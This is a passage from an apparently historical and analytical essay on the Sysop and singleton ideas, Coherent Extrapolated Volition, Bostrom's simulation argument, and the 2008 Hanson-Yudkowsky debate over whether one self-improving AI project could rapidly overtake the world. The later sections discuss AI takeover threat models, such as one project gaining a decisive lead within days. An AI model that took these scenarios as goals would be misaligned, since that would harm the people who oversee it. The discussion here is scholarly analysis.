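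If attack is stronger than defence, a single aggressor is enough to start a war. If defence is stronger, one ruler can create and torture trillions of victims inside a polis that nobody outside can breach. Yudkowsky called this the "hell polis" problem. If every new AI founds its own polis, some will eventually be bad.

This is the argument nigerweiss made twelve years later, and Yudkowsky used it as a reason to want a singleton. Under one operating system for the whole solar system, people could still build communities with their own rules, but the Sysop would step in if someone built one that let them create and abuse another mind. Even if Earth became a refuge for people who rejected the new technology, he expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence there, so that nobody could create "a tormentable AI on their home computer".

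The argument assumes that the Sysop itself would not be cruel. Suppose that one AI in fifty would turn out cruel (an invented figure). About twenty of a thousand polises would then be run by cruel AIs, while a single Sysop would have a 2% chance of being cruel to the whole solar system. If every polis had the same population, the expected number of victims would be the same in both cases. A Sysop is the better choice only if the first AI is more trustworthy than the average later one, so the case for it depends on the builders getting Friendliness right.

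Yudkowsky's forecast of a ban depended on a Friendly AI agreeing with him about the facts. He said that programmers don't get to decide whether there is a Sysop, because a Friendly AI would want one only as a means to an end. If someone showed that hell polises weren't a real danger, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, he would no longer have a reason to expect one. He also listed claims that, if true, would lead a Friendly AI to set up many independent civilizations instead. One was that it is unsafe to depend on a single system. Another was that the frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the frustration of people in hell polises.

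### Objections to the Sysop, December 2001

Some readers disliked the word Sysop because it suggested a ruler. Damien Broderick proposed alternatives such as "Custodian" and "Steward", but said the idea remained rather offensive whatever it was called. On 6 December Yudkowsky replied that people fear a powerful mind because the only minds they have known are human. He argued that a superintelligence with no wish to boss anyone around could be as impartial as a law of physics. Something with no mind at all might replace it, as in Gordon Worley's "Unix Reality", though he found that less plausible. He called the Sysop a prediction, not a decision, and said he discussed it to show that the danger of war between superhuman beings had at least one conceivable solution.

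The next day, Jeff Bone's *Re: Sysop yet again* (2001), posted to a separate mailing list called SL4, answered Brian Atkins, who had been defending the Singularity Institute's plans. Atkins had written that the institute was not building a Sysop but trying to build a mind with a low risk of becoming unfriendly, and that if this mind stayed Friendly, it would not develop into anything that was "not worth the risks". Bone rightly called this tautological. If "Friendly" means that the AI won't do anything we would regret, then Atkins's claim is true by definition and doesn't show whether anybody can build such an AI.

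Bone also thought that Atkins's goal, the most perfect universe possible, had no definition that everyone could accept. He argued that safety always requires giving up some liberty, citing what security fears were doing to civil liberties after the attacks of 11 September. He was thinking mainly of protection from accidents such as earthquakes and exploding stars. Simulating people without their consent raises a different conflict, between the owner's liberty to run any program and the simulated person's liberty to leave.

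Atkins had argued that a Sysop would be worth having even if it could prevent only 10% of bad things. This is a fair reply if the goal is to reduce the number of victims, but it doesn't help if the goal is to rule out unconsented simulations altogether.

Atkins wrote that nobody was giving a superintelligence orders, because such a being would decide for itself what it wanted. Bone agreed emphatically on this point and said it was the problem with Friendliness, which he took to be an attempt to constrain such a being. He still considered Friendliness the best plan available.

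### Leaving the rules to humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), Yudkowsky leaves the question of what the rules should be to humanity as a whole. He imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

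The first superintelligence would work out humanity's volition by estimating what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed strongly enough. This was meant to be a starting procedure, which could replace itself with a constitution, a legislature or anything else that humanity turned out to want.

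The procedure would weigh how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Both provisions should favour a ban on simulating people without their consent, if those who object to it feel strongly. But Yudkowsky demoted the provisions before he finished the essay, because they might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

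He then described how the vote could go wrong. If 80% of people are selfish even after extrapolation, they might approve a rule that anyone with computing power can do anything with it, "including creating innocent sentients and torturing them", because the rule would not harm them. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility". In 2001 he had expected the Sysop to make a simulated mind a citizen as soon as it became conscious. Now the count would start with the humans already alive, who would decide whom else to include, so the simulated minds at risk of torture would have no vote on the rule.

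When a reader suggested something very close to writing in the ban from the start, Yudkowsky refused. He said that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also asked himself what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and honestly wanted to get it right. He would not want them to write their own morality into it, so he concluded that he shouldn't write in his.

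Yudkowsky allowed for a Last Judge, a person who might look at the predicted outcome before the AI started and answer only yes or no. He also guessed that humanity's chosen replacement would contain a bill of rights. That guess is much weaker than his 2001 forecast, in which he expected the rule to protect every conscious being.

Yudkowsky also disowned part of the morality behind the 2001 rule. He wrote that he had been a "protected memory" libertarian, who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch". (Protected memory is the part of a computer's memory that other programs can't alter.) He was no longer sure of this view, because he thought much of human nature, not all of it bad, would disappear if people could never affect one another without consent.

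His hardest case was infants. A six-month-old baby doesn't want to become an adult, so an AI that respected only the baby's own wishes might turn it into some kind of super-infant. Bradbury had made a similar objection with his guardians. Yudkowsky did not endorse simulating people against their will, but he no longer held that consent settles every case, and he listed compulsory uploading of everyone among the things a future humanity might conceivably do that would horrify us. He was tentative about the new proposal too, calling the essay already obsolete and saying he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

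To find out what people would want, the AI in this proposal might also have to model them in so much detail that the models were themselves people. It would then have created billions of people without their consent before it could learn whether humanity objected. Yudkowsky thought cruder models might be enough, since the AI needed only the broad wishes of a population and not a perfect forecast of anyone. But he worried that restricting the AI to models that weren't conscious could bias its results, perhaps even on the question of what counts as a conscious simulation. He left the problem unresolved, writing, "Ask me again about this problem in a year."

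## How the simulation argument turns on a ban, from 2001 onward

Yudkowsky described the Sysop in a thread about whether we are simulated. At the time, Bostrom was circulating a draft of his argument that we might be, and Hanson had just written a paper on how to behave if we are. If advanced civilizations often simulate their own past, most people who believe they live in the early twenty-first century may be inside a computer, and we have no obvious way to rule out that we are among them. If nearly all advanced civilizations forbid such simulations, we are probably not simulated. A ban therefore matters to us both as possible creators of simulations and as possible victims of them.

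### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, calculates f_sim, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated, from three quantities:

- f_P, the fraction of civilizations at our level of technology that survive to become posthuman;
- f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, including any that contain at least some individuals with the interest and the means;
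- N_I, the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs.

Suppose there are *C* civilizations at our level, and that on average *H* people live in each before it becomes posthuman or dies out. That makes *C* × *H* unsimulated people. Of the *C* civilizations, *C* × f_P × f_I go on to run simulations. Each runs N_I of them, and each simulation replays a whole history with *H* people in it, so there are *C* × f_P × f_I × N_I × *H* simulated people. When we divide this by the number of all people, simulated or not, *C* and *H* cancel:

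f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The product f_P f_I N_I is the number of simulated people for every unsimulated one. Bostrom thinks N_I is enormous, in which case the product can be small only if f_P or f_I is very close to zero. So at least one of three things must be true: nearly every civilization fails to become posthuman (extinction), nearly every posthuman civilization refrains from running ancestor simulations (abstention), or nearly everybody with experiences like ours is simulated (simulation). Extinction here includes a permanent collapse of technology. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which of the three is true, and suggests dividing our confidence roughly evenly among them.

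He applies the fraction to us using what he calls a bland indifference principle. If 60% of people carried a stretch of junk DNA with no detectable effect, and you had never been tested for it, you should be 60% confident that you carried it. Likewise, if we knew that a fraction *x* of people with experiences like ours were simulated, and knew nothing that distinguished us from the rest, we should be *x* confident that we are simulated.

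Philosophers have disputed this step from the start. Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?*, distinguished five readings of the principle and argued that none of them supports Bostrom's conclusion. One worry is that a person who really sees a table has evidence that a simulated person lacks, even if the two have identical experiences. David Chalmers answers this with an example in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*. If you know that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are holograms, you should be 90% confident that the zebra you see in a zoo is a hologram, even if it is real.

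The formula also contained a mistake, which Bostrom and Kulczycki first reported in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). It uses the same average population *H* for every civilization. Imagine one civilization of a trillion people that dies out, and another of a billion people that becomes posthuman and simulates its history ten times. Half of the civilizations became posthuman, so the formula puts the simulated share of people at 5/6, or 83%. But only 10 billion of the 1,011 billion people are simulated, or about 1%. Their simplest repair assumes that civilizations which run many simulations are not astronomically smaller beforehand than those which don't. They argue that even a million-fold difference would be harmless, because N_I is so large. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports serious errors in the repaired versions too, found while trying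 to write them in predicate logic. It offers corrected versions, but describes them as much less impressive than the argument first appeared.

### What a simulation would cost

N_I can be enormous only if each simulation takes little of a civilization's computing power. Bostrom assumes that most of the computation goes into simulating people's brains. He estimates that about 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, at 30 million seconds a year, and that simulating one brain takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He gives the total as roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but his figures multiply to about fifteen times that, 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷. He says an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much to the argument, and he is right for a civilization with planet-sized computers.

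It matters more to a private hobbyist. nigerweiss thought that hundreds of kilograms of hardware would be enough, but gave no calculation. Bostrom cites a design by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that performs 10²¹ instructions per second. If the cube is one cubic centimetre and weighs a gram, and an instruction counts as one operation, 300 kilograms of these cubes perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations per second. At that rate, Bostrom's stated totals would take between 39 days and 106 years, and the corrected totals between 19 months and about 1,600 years. These estimates leave out the power supply and the cooling.

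So the comment was about right for a patient owner of Drexler's hardware, but it greatly understated what could be done with the matter nigerweiss had specified, which was "at the fundamental limits of computation". The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an upper bound of 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram, and a computer near that limit would simulate human history in a tiny fraction of a second.

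An owner who wanted company, rather than a simulation of all of history, would need much less computation. The same 300 kilograms of Drexler's cubes could simulate fifty years in a medieval town of 10,000 people in about 83 minutes, using Bostrom's highest figure for a brain. Such a simulation would hardly affect f_sim, but it would still contain 10,000 people who had not agreed to be there.

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that simulating our universe is nearly impossible because the computation would take more energy than is available. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that the simulators only have to produce what the people inside can observe, not a whole universe, and can fill in the details when somebody looks. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a blog post accompanying a published response to Vazza, also argues that physicists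 are targeting the wrong hypothesis, but grants that a universe like ours cannot simulate a similar one.

Chalmers points out that a hurricane leaves traces on everything around it, so a simplified model of one could leave discrepancies for scientists to discover later. Bostrom suggests that the simulators could edit the brains of anyone who notices, or run that part again. That would work, but they would have to track what everybody in the simulation believes. The estimate of the computing power needed is probably good enough to show that a rich civilization could run many simulations, but not how many.

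### How nearly universal a ban would have to be

Abstention is the alternative that depends on who ends up in power. For it to be true, Bostrom writes, virtually all posthuman civilizations must lack individuals with both the resources and the interest to run ancestor simulations, or have "reliably enforced laws" that stop them. This extends nigerweiss's condition from our own future to every civilization. In Hanson's future, wealthy individuals exist, so abstention requires either that they lack interest or that laws work without a singleton. In Yudkowsky's future, the Sysop makes and enforces the law.

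Some invented numbers show how demanding the condition is. Let one civilization in ten become posthuman (f_P = 0.1), and let each civilization that permits ancestor simulations run a million of them (N_I = 1,000,000). Count a civilization towards f_I only if somebody in it is free to go ahead, so that a perfectly enforced ban takes it out of the count. Then:

| Posthuman civilizations that enforce a ban | Simulated people per unsimulated person | f_sim |
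|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.99999 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99.99999% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A ban in 99% of civilizations makes almost no difference to the probability that we are simulated. For f_sim to fall below one half, fewer than one posthuman civilization in 100,000 can permit ancestor simulations. That threshold assumes a million simulations per permissive civilization, which is a modest number. Bostrom cites Bradbury's estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Even at the corrected upper estimate of the computation required, one such machine would finish a million simulations in fifteen seconds. If each permissive civilization ran one for a year, fewer than one civilization in 200 billion could permit the practice.

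These percentages are easy to confuse with our confidence that a ban is universal. Suppose you are 99% confident that every posthuman civilization bans ancestor simulations, for some reason that applies to all of them, and 1% confident that none does. Chalmers says that your confidence in being simulated should equal the fraction of people you expect to be simulated. Here that is 99% of zero plus 1% of nearly one, or about 1%. If instead 99% of civilizations ban the simulations, the result is 99.9%.

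That result doesn't adjust the probability of either hypothesis for the number of people it contains. Some philosophers think we should favour a hypothesis in proportion to how many people would be in our situation if it were true. In this example, that rule would multiply the weight of the 1% by about 100,000, and the answer would go back up to 99.9%. Bostrom's indifference principle makes no such adjustment, since it covers only how to divide our confidence among the people who exist if a given hypothesis is true.

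Bostrom's argument implies that anyone who doubts we are simulated must be confident in extinction or abstention. Birch, who attacks the argument, calculates that a person who gives those two outcomes a combined probability of 0.7 must give roughly 0.3 or more to being simulated.

### Bostrom's answer to Yudkowsky

Bostrom saw in 2001 that abstention from simulating people had to be nearly universal. On 13 March, the day before Yudkowsky joined the discussion, Hanson joked that anyone who wishes great wealth on their descendants should hope to be simulated. Bostrom replied that abstention would be the best outcome, and that it "entails a strong convergence hypothesis". This hypothesis is that nearly all advanced civilizations end up with the same rule about simulating people, or the same lack of interest in it. In this post he meant lack of interest, since he wrote that practically all of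 them would have to lose "a typical human motivation".

Yudkowsky's Sysop suggested another route, through an enforced rule. On 15 March Bostrom replied to Yudkowsky's claim that we are on track for either extermination or Friendliness. He agreed that we might well develop into a singleton, and gave three reasons. We might realize that only a singleton can prevent a "black goo" disaster, in which destructive machines copy themselves. We might see that avoiding the unrestrained race to the stars in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* takes that much coordination. Or, if there is a singularity, the power that emerges from it might be strong enough to take control.

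A posthuman civilization might develop into a singleton that prevents its members from running ancestor simulations. Bostrom wrote that the problematic assumption is that "virtually every posthuman civilization does so, and into the same kind of singleton". He called this a rather strong convergence hypothesis, but he also thought it a real possibility and "the scenario that we should hope is correct".

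He had good reason to hope for abstention, because it is the only option that leaves us both real and likely to survive. If the extinction hypothesis is true, we will almost certainly die out before becoming posthuman. If we are simulated, the simulators may switch us off when we start to need a lot of computing power, and a posthuman civilization would need a great deal. Hanson made a similar point to Bradbury on the same day. The late part of a simulated history takes vastly more computation than the early part, so there should be many more simulations of eras like ours than of civilizations advanced enough to run simulations themselves. Most simulated people in our position would therefore never see the future they were expecting.

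In the same message Bostrom answered Bradbury, who saw no harm in virtual carnage. He wrote that a simulation is an event in the physical universe, and that if the beings in it are conscious, their well-being counts as much as that of anyone with a biological brain. He concluded that if a mind is so powerful that thinking about somebody in detail brings that person into existence, its freedom of thought can't be unlimited, just as parents are not free to have a child and maltreat it.

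### What could make civilizations converge

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom considers whether all advanced civilizations might come to see running ancestor simulations as wrong because of the suffering inside them. He is sceptical, since most of us think it good that the human race exists, and it is not clear why creating another one would be immoral. Agreement about ethics would also not be enough without a social structure that can effectively ban what people consider immoral.

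Posthumans might instead stop wanting to run such simulations. They may have nothing to learn from re-running history, and they may regard entertainment as a clumsy way to get pleasure when they could stimulate the brain directly. *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's (2009) restatement in *Analysis*, describes abstention roughly as almost all mature civilizations losing interest. Someone who reads only that summary would miss the possibility of a ban.

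Yudkowsky's 2001 view offers a third route to convergence. If every civilization ends in either extermination or Friendliness, as he expected ours to, then abstention would be true even if Friendliness were rare, because the failures would not run simulations either. But this requires that almost no civilization end any other way. If even one posthuman civilization in a thousand ended up with many independent owners, or with a ruler that liked to watch history, simulated people would outnumber unsimulated people by a hundred to one in the example above.

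A ban would only have to cover conscious simulations. Chalmers says several things could block the simulation argument, including simulators choosing not to make their characters conscious. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested to Bradbury that historical simulations use zombies. If every civilization did this successfully, there could be trillions of simulated Romans, and we would know that we were not simulations of that kind because we are conscious.

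Harris proposes that self-interest could keep civilizations from simulating people, even without shared ethics or a police force. A civilization that can't be sure it is unsimulated has to worry about overloading the computer it may be running on. If it creates simulated people, they may create others in turn, and so on until the computer running all of them runs out of capacity or its owners shut it down. Anyone who wants to survive therefore has a reason not to start. Harris contrasts this with climate change and nuclear weapons, where states get bad results because each gains by defecting. With simulations, each party has a reason to hold back whatever the others do.

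This reason applies to every civilization, as convergence requires. But under the formula, a civilization counts as interested if it contains a few willing individuals, and some people do dangerous things despite fearing for their lives. The reason also undermines itself, because if fear kept everybody from simulating people, nobody would be simulated and there would be nothing to fear. Harris notes that the philosopher Preston Greene had found this instability in the decision whether to simulate.

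### What our own future can tell us

If Yudkowsky is right about our future and a Sysop forms here, it could stop our descendants from simulating people, but it could do nothing about any computer already simulating us, because that computer would be outside the world the Sysop controls.

Brian Eggleston similarly argues that the formula should not count the people our own descendants simulate when we ask whether we are simulated, because we can't be among them. Only simulations by some other civilization can count, so the answer depends on how likely we think it is that another civilization exists. A simulated person could reason the same way and correctly conclude that their own descendants did not create them, but they would be wrong to conclude that nobody did.

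Cannon (2025), in *Technological Uniformity Saves the Simulation*, replies to Eggleston with a principle of technological uniformity: if one civilization achieves a feasible and useful technology, others in similar conditions probably do too. He points to eyes like ours in octopuses, and to writing, which several societies invented separately. If we start simulating people, we should become more confident that others have too.

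By the same reasoning, a ban here would be evidence of bans elsewhere, but much weaker support for abstention. Suppose we start by treating every share of posthuman civilizations that enforce a ban, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. The chance that the share exceeds 99.999% is then one in 100,000, and learning that our own civilization enforces a ban raises it only to one in 50,000. If we had instead given a 10% probability to some common cause that produces a ban everywhere, and spread the other 90% evenly as before, our own ban would raise the 10% to about 18%. The reason for the ban would therefore be more informative than the ban itself. The ban would be good evidence of convergence if it followed from something every superintelligence discovers, but poor evidence if it depended on who happened to win a race.

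Our own choice would settle the matter if we were the only unsimulated humanlike civilization. Chalmers points out that we may be, and that we may never create simulated people. Convergence would then require only one civilization to abstain, which is far easier to believe. But it is hard to know that we are alone. An empty sky doesn't show it, because a simulator could also leave the sky empty to save money.

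### Hanson on simulators and their interest in the past

*How To Live In A Simulation*, which Hanson first posted on 14 March 2001, assumes that some of our descendants will be free to run simulations and considers what that implies for us. He expects most simulations to be entertainment. His example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one guest from the future. The simulation might last a single night and include only the people in the building. If the guest went for a walk, the partygoers might vanish to make room for people in the street. Somebody who knew this would try to keep the guest amused and would not save for retirement.

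We don't know anything so specific, but Hanson argues that even a small chance of being simulated should shift our decisions a little. He says we should live more for today, care less about distant people who may be only extras, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around us happy, since they may be visitors. Bostrom's FAQ says that these considerations may be sound as far as they go, but are weak and partly outweighed by others. Most of Hanson's examples would be illegal under the Sysop because they involve people who haven't consented, such as the partygoers who, unlike the guest, did not choose to be there.

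Hanson doubts that he is simulated. In *Sim Argument Confidence* (2020), he calls Bostrom's argument very solid but expects our descendants to abstain from simulating people like us, for reasons that don't depend on a ban. He says that we spend very little time today on simulations of typical farmers or foragers, and that our descendants will prefer stories about creatures like themselves. He also repeats his point that people near subsistence can't afford conscious characters.

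That last reason doesn't apply to the rich minority in his future. His undated post *Fading Past Blocks Simulation Argument* deals with them better, because it counts simulated people instead of asking whether anyone is interested. Suppose the population grows at a rate *g*, a constant fraction *a* of all people are simulated ancestors, and interest in people who lived a time *t* ago falls off as e^(−*bgt*). If *b* is greater than one, interest fades faster than the population grows. Adding up all the future simulations of people alive now, and dividing by the number of people alive now, gives

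F = ab / (b − 1)

and the chance of being simulated is F / (F + 1). With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.2, F is 0.6 and the chance is 3/8. With *a* = 0.001, it is about 0.6%.

A partly enforced ban reduces the chance of being simulated far more in this model than in Bostrom's. If 99% of civilizations enforced a ban and the rest had *a* = 0.1, the average *a* would be 0.001, and the chance of being simulated would fall from 37.5% to 0.6%. With Bostrom's formula and a million simulations each, the same ban left it at 99.9%. The difference comes from Hanson's limit on how many simulations of any one period there will ever be.

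The limit depends on *b* staying above one. Hanson's evidence is that books mention a given year less as it recedes into the past, and that this decline has been faster than population growth. A commenter on the 2020 post objected that, judging by Google searches, ancient Rome, Egypt and Greece attract about as much interest as the American Civil War. Hanson's forecast makes the condition harder to meet. If the em population doubled every month for two years along with the economy, interest in our time would have to fall by a factor of more than 17 million over the same period. Hanson measures *t* in cultural time, so this could happen if culture changed equally fast. But the biological humans who owned much of the wealth would still remember our time well.

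### Birch's objection

Birch raises a different objection, that the argument relies on what he calls selective scepticism, which he sees no good reason to accept. Bostrom needs us to have good evidence about the physical limits of computation, because otherwise he has no reason to think N_I is large. He also needs us to have no evidence about whether we are simulated, because otherwise the indifference principle doesn't apply. But if I can't tell whether I have two physical hands, it is odd to suppose that I can tell how fast a planet-sized computer would run.

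Bostrom's FAQ answers an earlier version of the objection by arguing that at least one of the three alternatives holds whether or not we are simulated. If we are not simulated, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument works. If we are, the simulation alternative is true.

Birch had anticipated this reply. If we are simulated, we can infer only that somebody managed to run at least one simulation. The real limits on computing might be so tight that simulating a single person takes a computer the size of a galaxy, in which case most people would not be simulated. He adapts the junk DNA example to show how this affects the probabilities. Suppose someone tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence, but the information is reliable only for people who don't carry it. If you are a carrier, the true figure could be anything. Birch argues that you therefore need not be at least 60%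 confident that you carry it.

Chalmers replies that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, the most likely explanation is that we are in a simulation. Teruji Thomas (2024) has since made a related argument that he is much more likely to be simulated than not. Birch's objection seems strongest against simulations of invented worlds, whose physics could be anything. It is weaker against strict ancestor simulations, because a civilization that re-creates its own past has a reason to give the inhabitants its own physics, which would make their evidence about computers roughly right.

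## The 2008 debate on whether one AI project would overtake the world

Bostrom's calculation depends on how often civilizations end up under one power, and the only civilization we can study is our own. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project would overtake the world on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and their comments, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

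"Foom" was the debaters' word for a very fast rise in capability inside one AI project that leaves the rest of the world behind. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence could speed up growth enormously, and Hanson expected the economy to double every week to month. They disagreed about where the growth would happen. Hanson thought the whole economy would speed up together, with firms buying from and copying one another. Yudkowsky thought a single machine could go from weak and obscure to strong enough to take over while everyone else made little progress.

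### Recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky starts from what he calls optimization, the search for rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Randomly shuffling a car's atoms would almost certainly produce something that couldn't travel at all. Natural selection and human engineers both find designs that rare, but the search process itself has hardly changed in either case. Evolution produced cats from microbes, yet the way it works changed only a few times, for instance when sex began to recombine genes. Scientists have accumulated discoveries with brains structured like those of the first farmers.

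An AI that understood its own code could break this pattern by improving its own ability to design, a process called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected one of two outcomes. A weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own code, much as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being able to rewire its brain. Above some threshold, each improvement would make the next one easier to find, and capability would rise sharply until the hardware limited it.

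Yudkowsky summed up one version of the argument in a slogan: if computing power doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers do the research? If the researchers are programs that think twice as fast on chips that are twice as fast, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9, the third takes four and a half, and the whole infinite series finishes in 36 months. Yudkowsky thought the acceleration would last only as long as chips would otherwise have kept improving exponentially, so he didn't expect computing power to become infinite.

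Hanson replied that anyone can get this result by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. Real economies contain many such loops, and they usually add up to steady exponential growth. The chip example is open to this objection because a new chip needs factories and test runs as well as ideas, and designers who think faster don't get a factory built sooner.

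Yudkowsky also believed that intelligence rests mostly on a few deep principles, which a small team could find. As evidence, he pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do what one person can. He argued that because the two brains are so alike in design, modest changes must have brought very large gains. He saw no reason for the gains to stop at the human level, because neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and human thinkers waste most of their effort. He guessed that correcting the visible flaws in how scientists think would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold.

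Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. This seems right. Evolution's clumsy work is good evidence that better minds are possible, but we can infer little from it about how quickly anyone, human or machine, could find them.

Hanson also tested the theory against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, he reasoned, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three speed-ups look similar in size. Yudkowsky objected that this overinterpreted him. He accepted that an ordinary innovation can have a huge effect by opening the way to others, but he argued that history shows how fast progress goes *without* recursion and that we should expect it to go much faster with it. His view is hard to test against history because, by his account, nothing in the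 past was fully recursive.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson began his side of the November exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has chosen a set of tools that can improve one another. The company plans to spend millions improving them, using each better version to build the next. It will keep its main advances to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

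The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for the people who build computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen what was coming earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had traveled to the future and seen modern software. He wrote that an effective tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

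Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". *Engelbart and future of nanotechnology* (2008), a reader's blog post, summarizes why he thought Engelbart fell short. Most thinking happens in hidden processes that no mouse or screen can reach, so better controls improve it less than Engelbart hoped. Engelbart also imagined how somebody as clever as himself would use the tools, but other people weren't as clever, and the tools couldn't make them so.

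This explains why Engelbart's loop fizzled. It ran through human brains, which didn't change. But a machine rewriting itself might still need thousands of small insights, and it could do without the large community only if it could find them by itself.

### Content and architecture

Hanson eventually put the disagreement in terms of content and architecture. A system's content is its small modular features, and its architecture is its most important and least modular ones. In an encyclopedia, for example, the articles are content and the scheme that organizes them is architecture. If AI improves mainly by gathering content, developers can agree on standards, trade it and advance more or less together, but if AI improves mainly through architecture, one team with a better idea can leave the others behind.

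Hanson took his view partly from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving program anyone had made. Its improvement stalled, and Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. He therefore started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky said Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. He thought intelligence was the ability to learn many things, and that recording a great many sentences wouldn't produce it.

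Hanson asked how many architectural insights an AI project would need to take over the world. He thought twenty would be nowhere near enough, even if each made the system twice as effective and together they multiplied its power by about a million. In the AI research he had looked at, he saw endless variations on a few recycled ideas.

They also disagreed about whether AIs would trade knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that if two AIs of different designs each learn what an apple is, they store the concept in what amounts to two languages. AI researchers in 2008 rarely imported knowledge from another system, because it was easier to relearn everything from raw examples. Hanson replied that new technologies always begin in many incompatible styles and then settle on a standard, after which those who keep odd designs tend to lose out.

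An exchange about babies narrowed their disagreement. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing child gets raw data or prepared data. Hanson said that it gets both, along with inborn hints about which patterns to look for, and that a machine would likewise have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky expected his AI to learn from a few programmers at first and later from a huge pool of electronic data. The two positions are compatible, because a machine that learned from what people had already written would inherit human content, as Hanson required, without trading with any other AI. One project would pull ahead only if its rivals couldn't learn as well from the same writing.

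### What a lead is worth

Suppose two projects improve at the same exponential rate, but one started earlier. If its lead is *L* and capability doubles in a time *d*, the leader is always 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival. A four-month lead therefore makes it 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times as capable if capability doubles yearly, but 2⁸, or 256, times as capable if it doubles every half month. The leader would have an ordinary commercial advantage in the first case but may not need to negotiate with its rival in the second.

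Hanson answered that leaks shorten the lead. Employees talk, competitors study the products on sale, and shared standards make it easier for rivals to use what they learn. If the leader's discoveries reach its rivals within a month, its effective lead is at most a month, however early it started.

| Capability doubles every | Four-month lead | Leaks cut it to one month | Leaks cut it to one week |
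|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.26 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Month | 16 | 2 | 1.17 |
| Half month | 256 | 4 | 1.38 |
| Day | about 5 × 10³⁶ | about 1.4 billion | 128 |

No project could reach the figures for daily doubling, since it would run out of hardware long before doubling 120 times. But the figures show that leaks keep rivals close, as Hanson argued, only if information spreads faster than capability doubles. Spies, job changes and product launches all spread information at human speed. Hanson recognized this, and wrote that he mainly doubted that a foom would be so much shorter than the usual leads between teams and the time they need to react.

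Hanson thought history supported his view. Life left no trace of its competitors and humans left chimpanzees far behind, in his view mainly because innovations could hardly leak across those gaps. Farmers and industrialists could copy one another, and their leads were much smaller. Shulman objected that firms often keep technical secrets for months and armies for much longer. The makers of the atomic bomb failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, with which some of the scientists sympathized, but were better at keeping them from the Nazis.

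Yudkowsky thought a day might be enough for one project to overtake the world. If full-scale nanotechnology already existed, he wrote, the first state to run researchers on a chip might speed them up to a million times human speed within a couple of hours. At that speed, each researcher would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day.

Hanson guessed that to overpower the world, an AI would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. It would start out far less capable than one person and would have to become roughly 10¹⁰ times as capable as one, since there are about 10¹⁰ people. That growth is about 66 doublings (he wrote sixty), or one every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and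 more after that.

Yudkowsky argued that a foom could happen in a week, but his case didn't depend on it. A two-gigahertz processor core performs about 10¹⁵ operations in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. If the number of operations a foom needs could be almost anything, it is unlikely to fall between those two figures, so a foom should take less than a week or more than a century. He called this a fairly naive version of the argument, and it is, because it treats every order of magnitude as about equally likely and ignores anything the AI has to wait for outside the processor.

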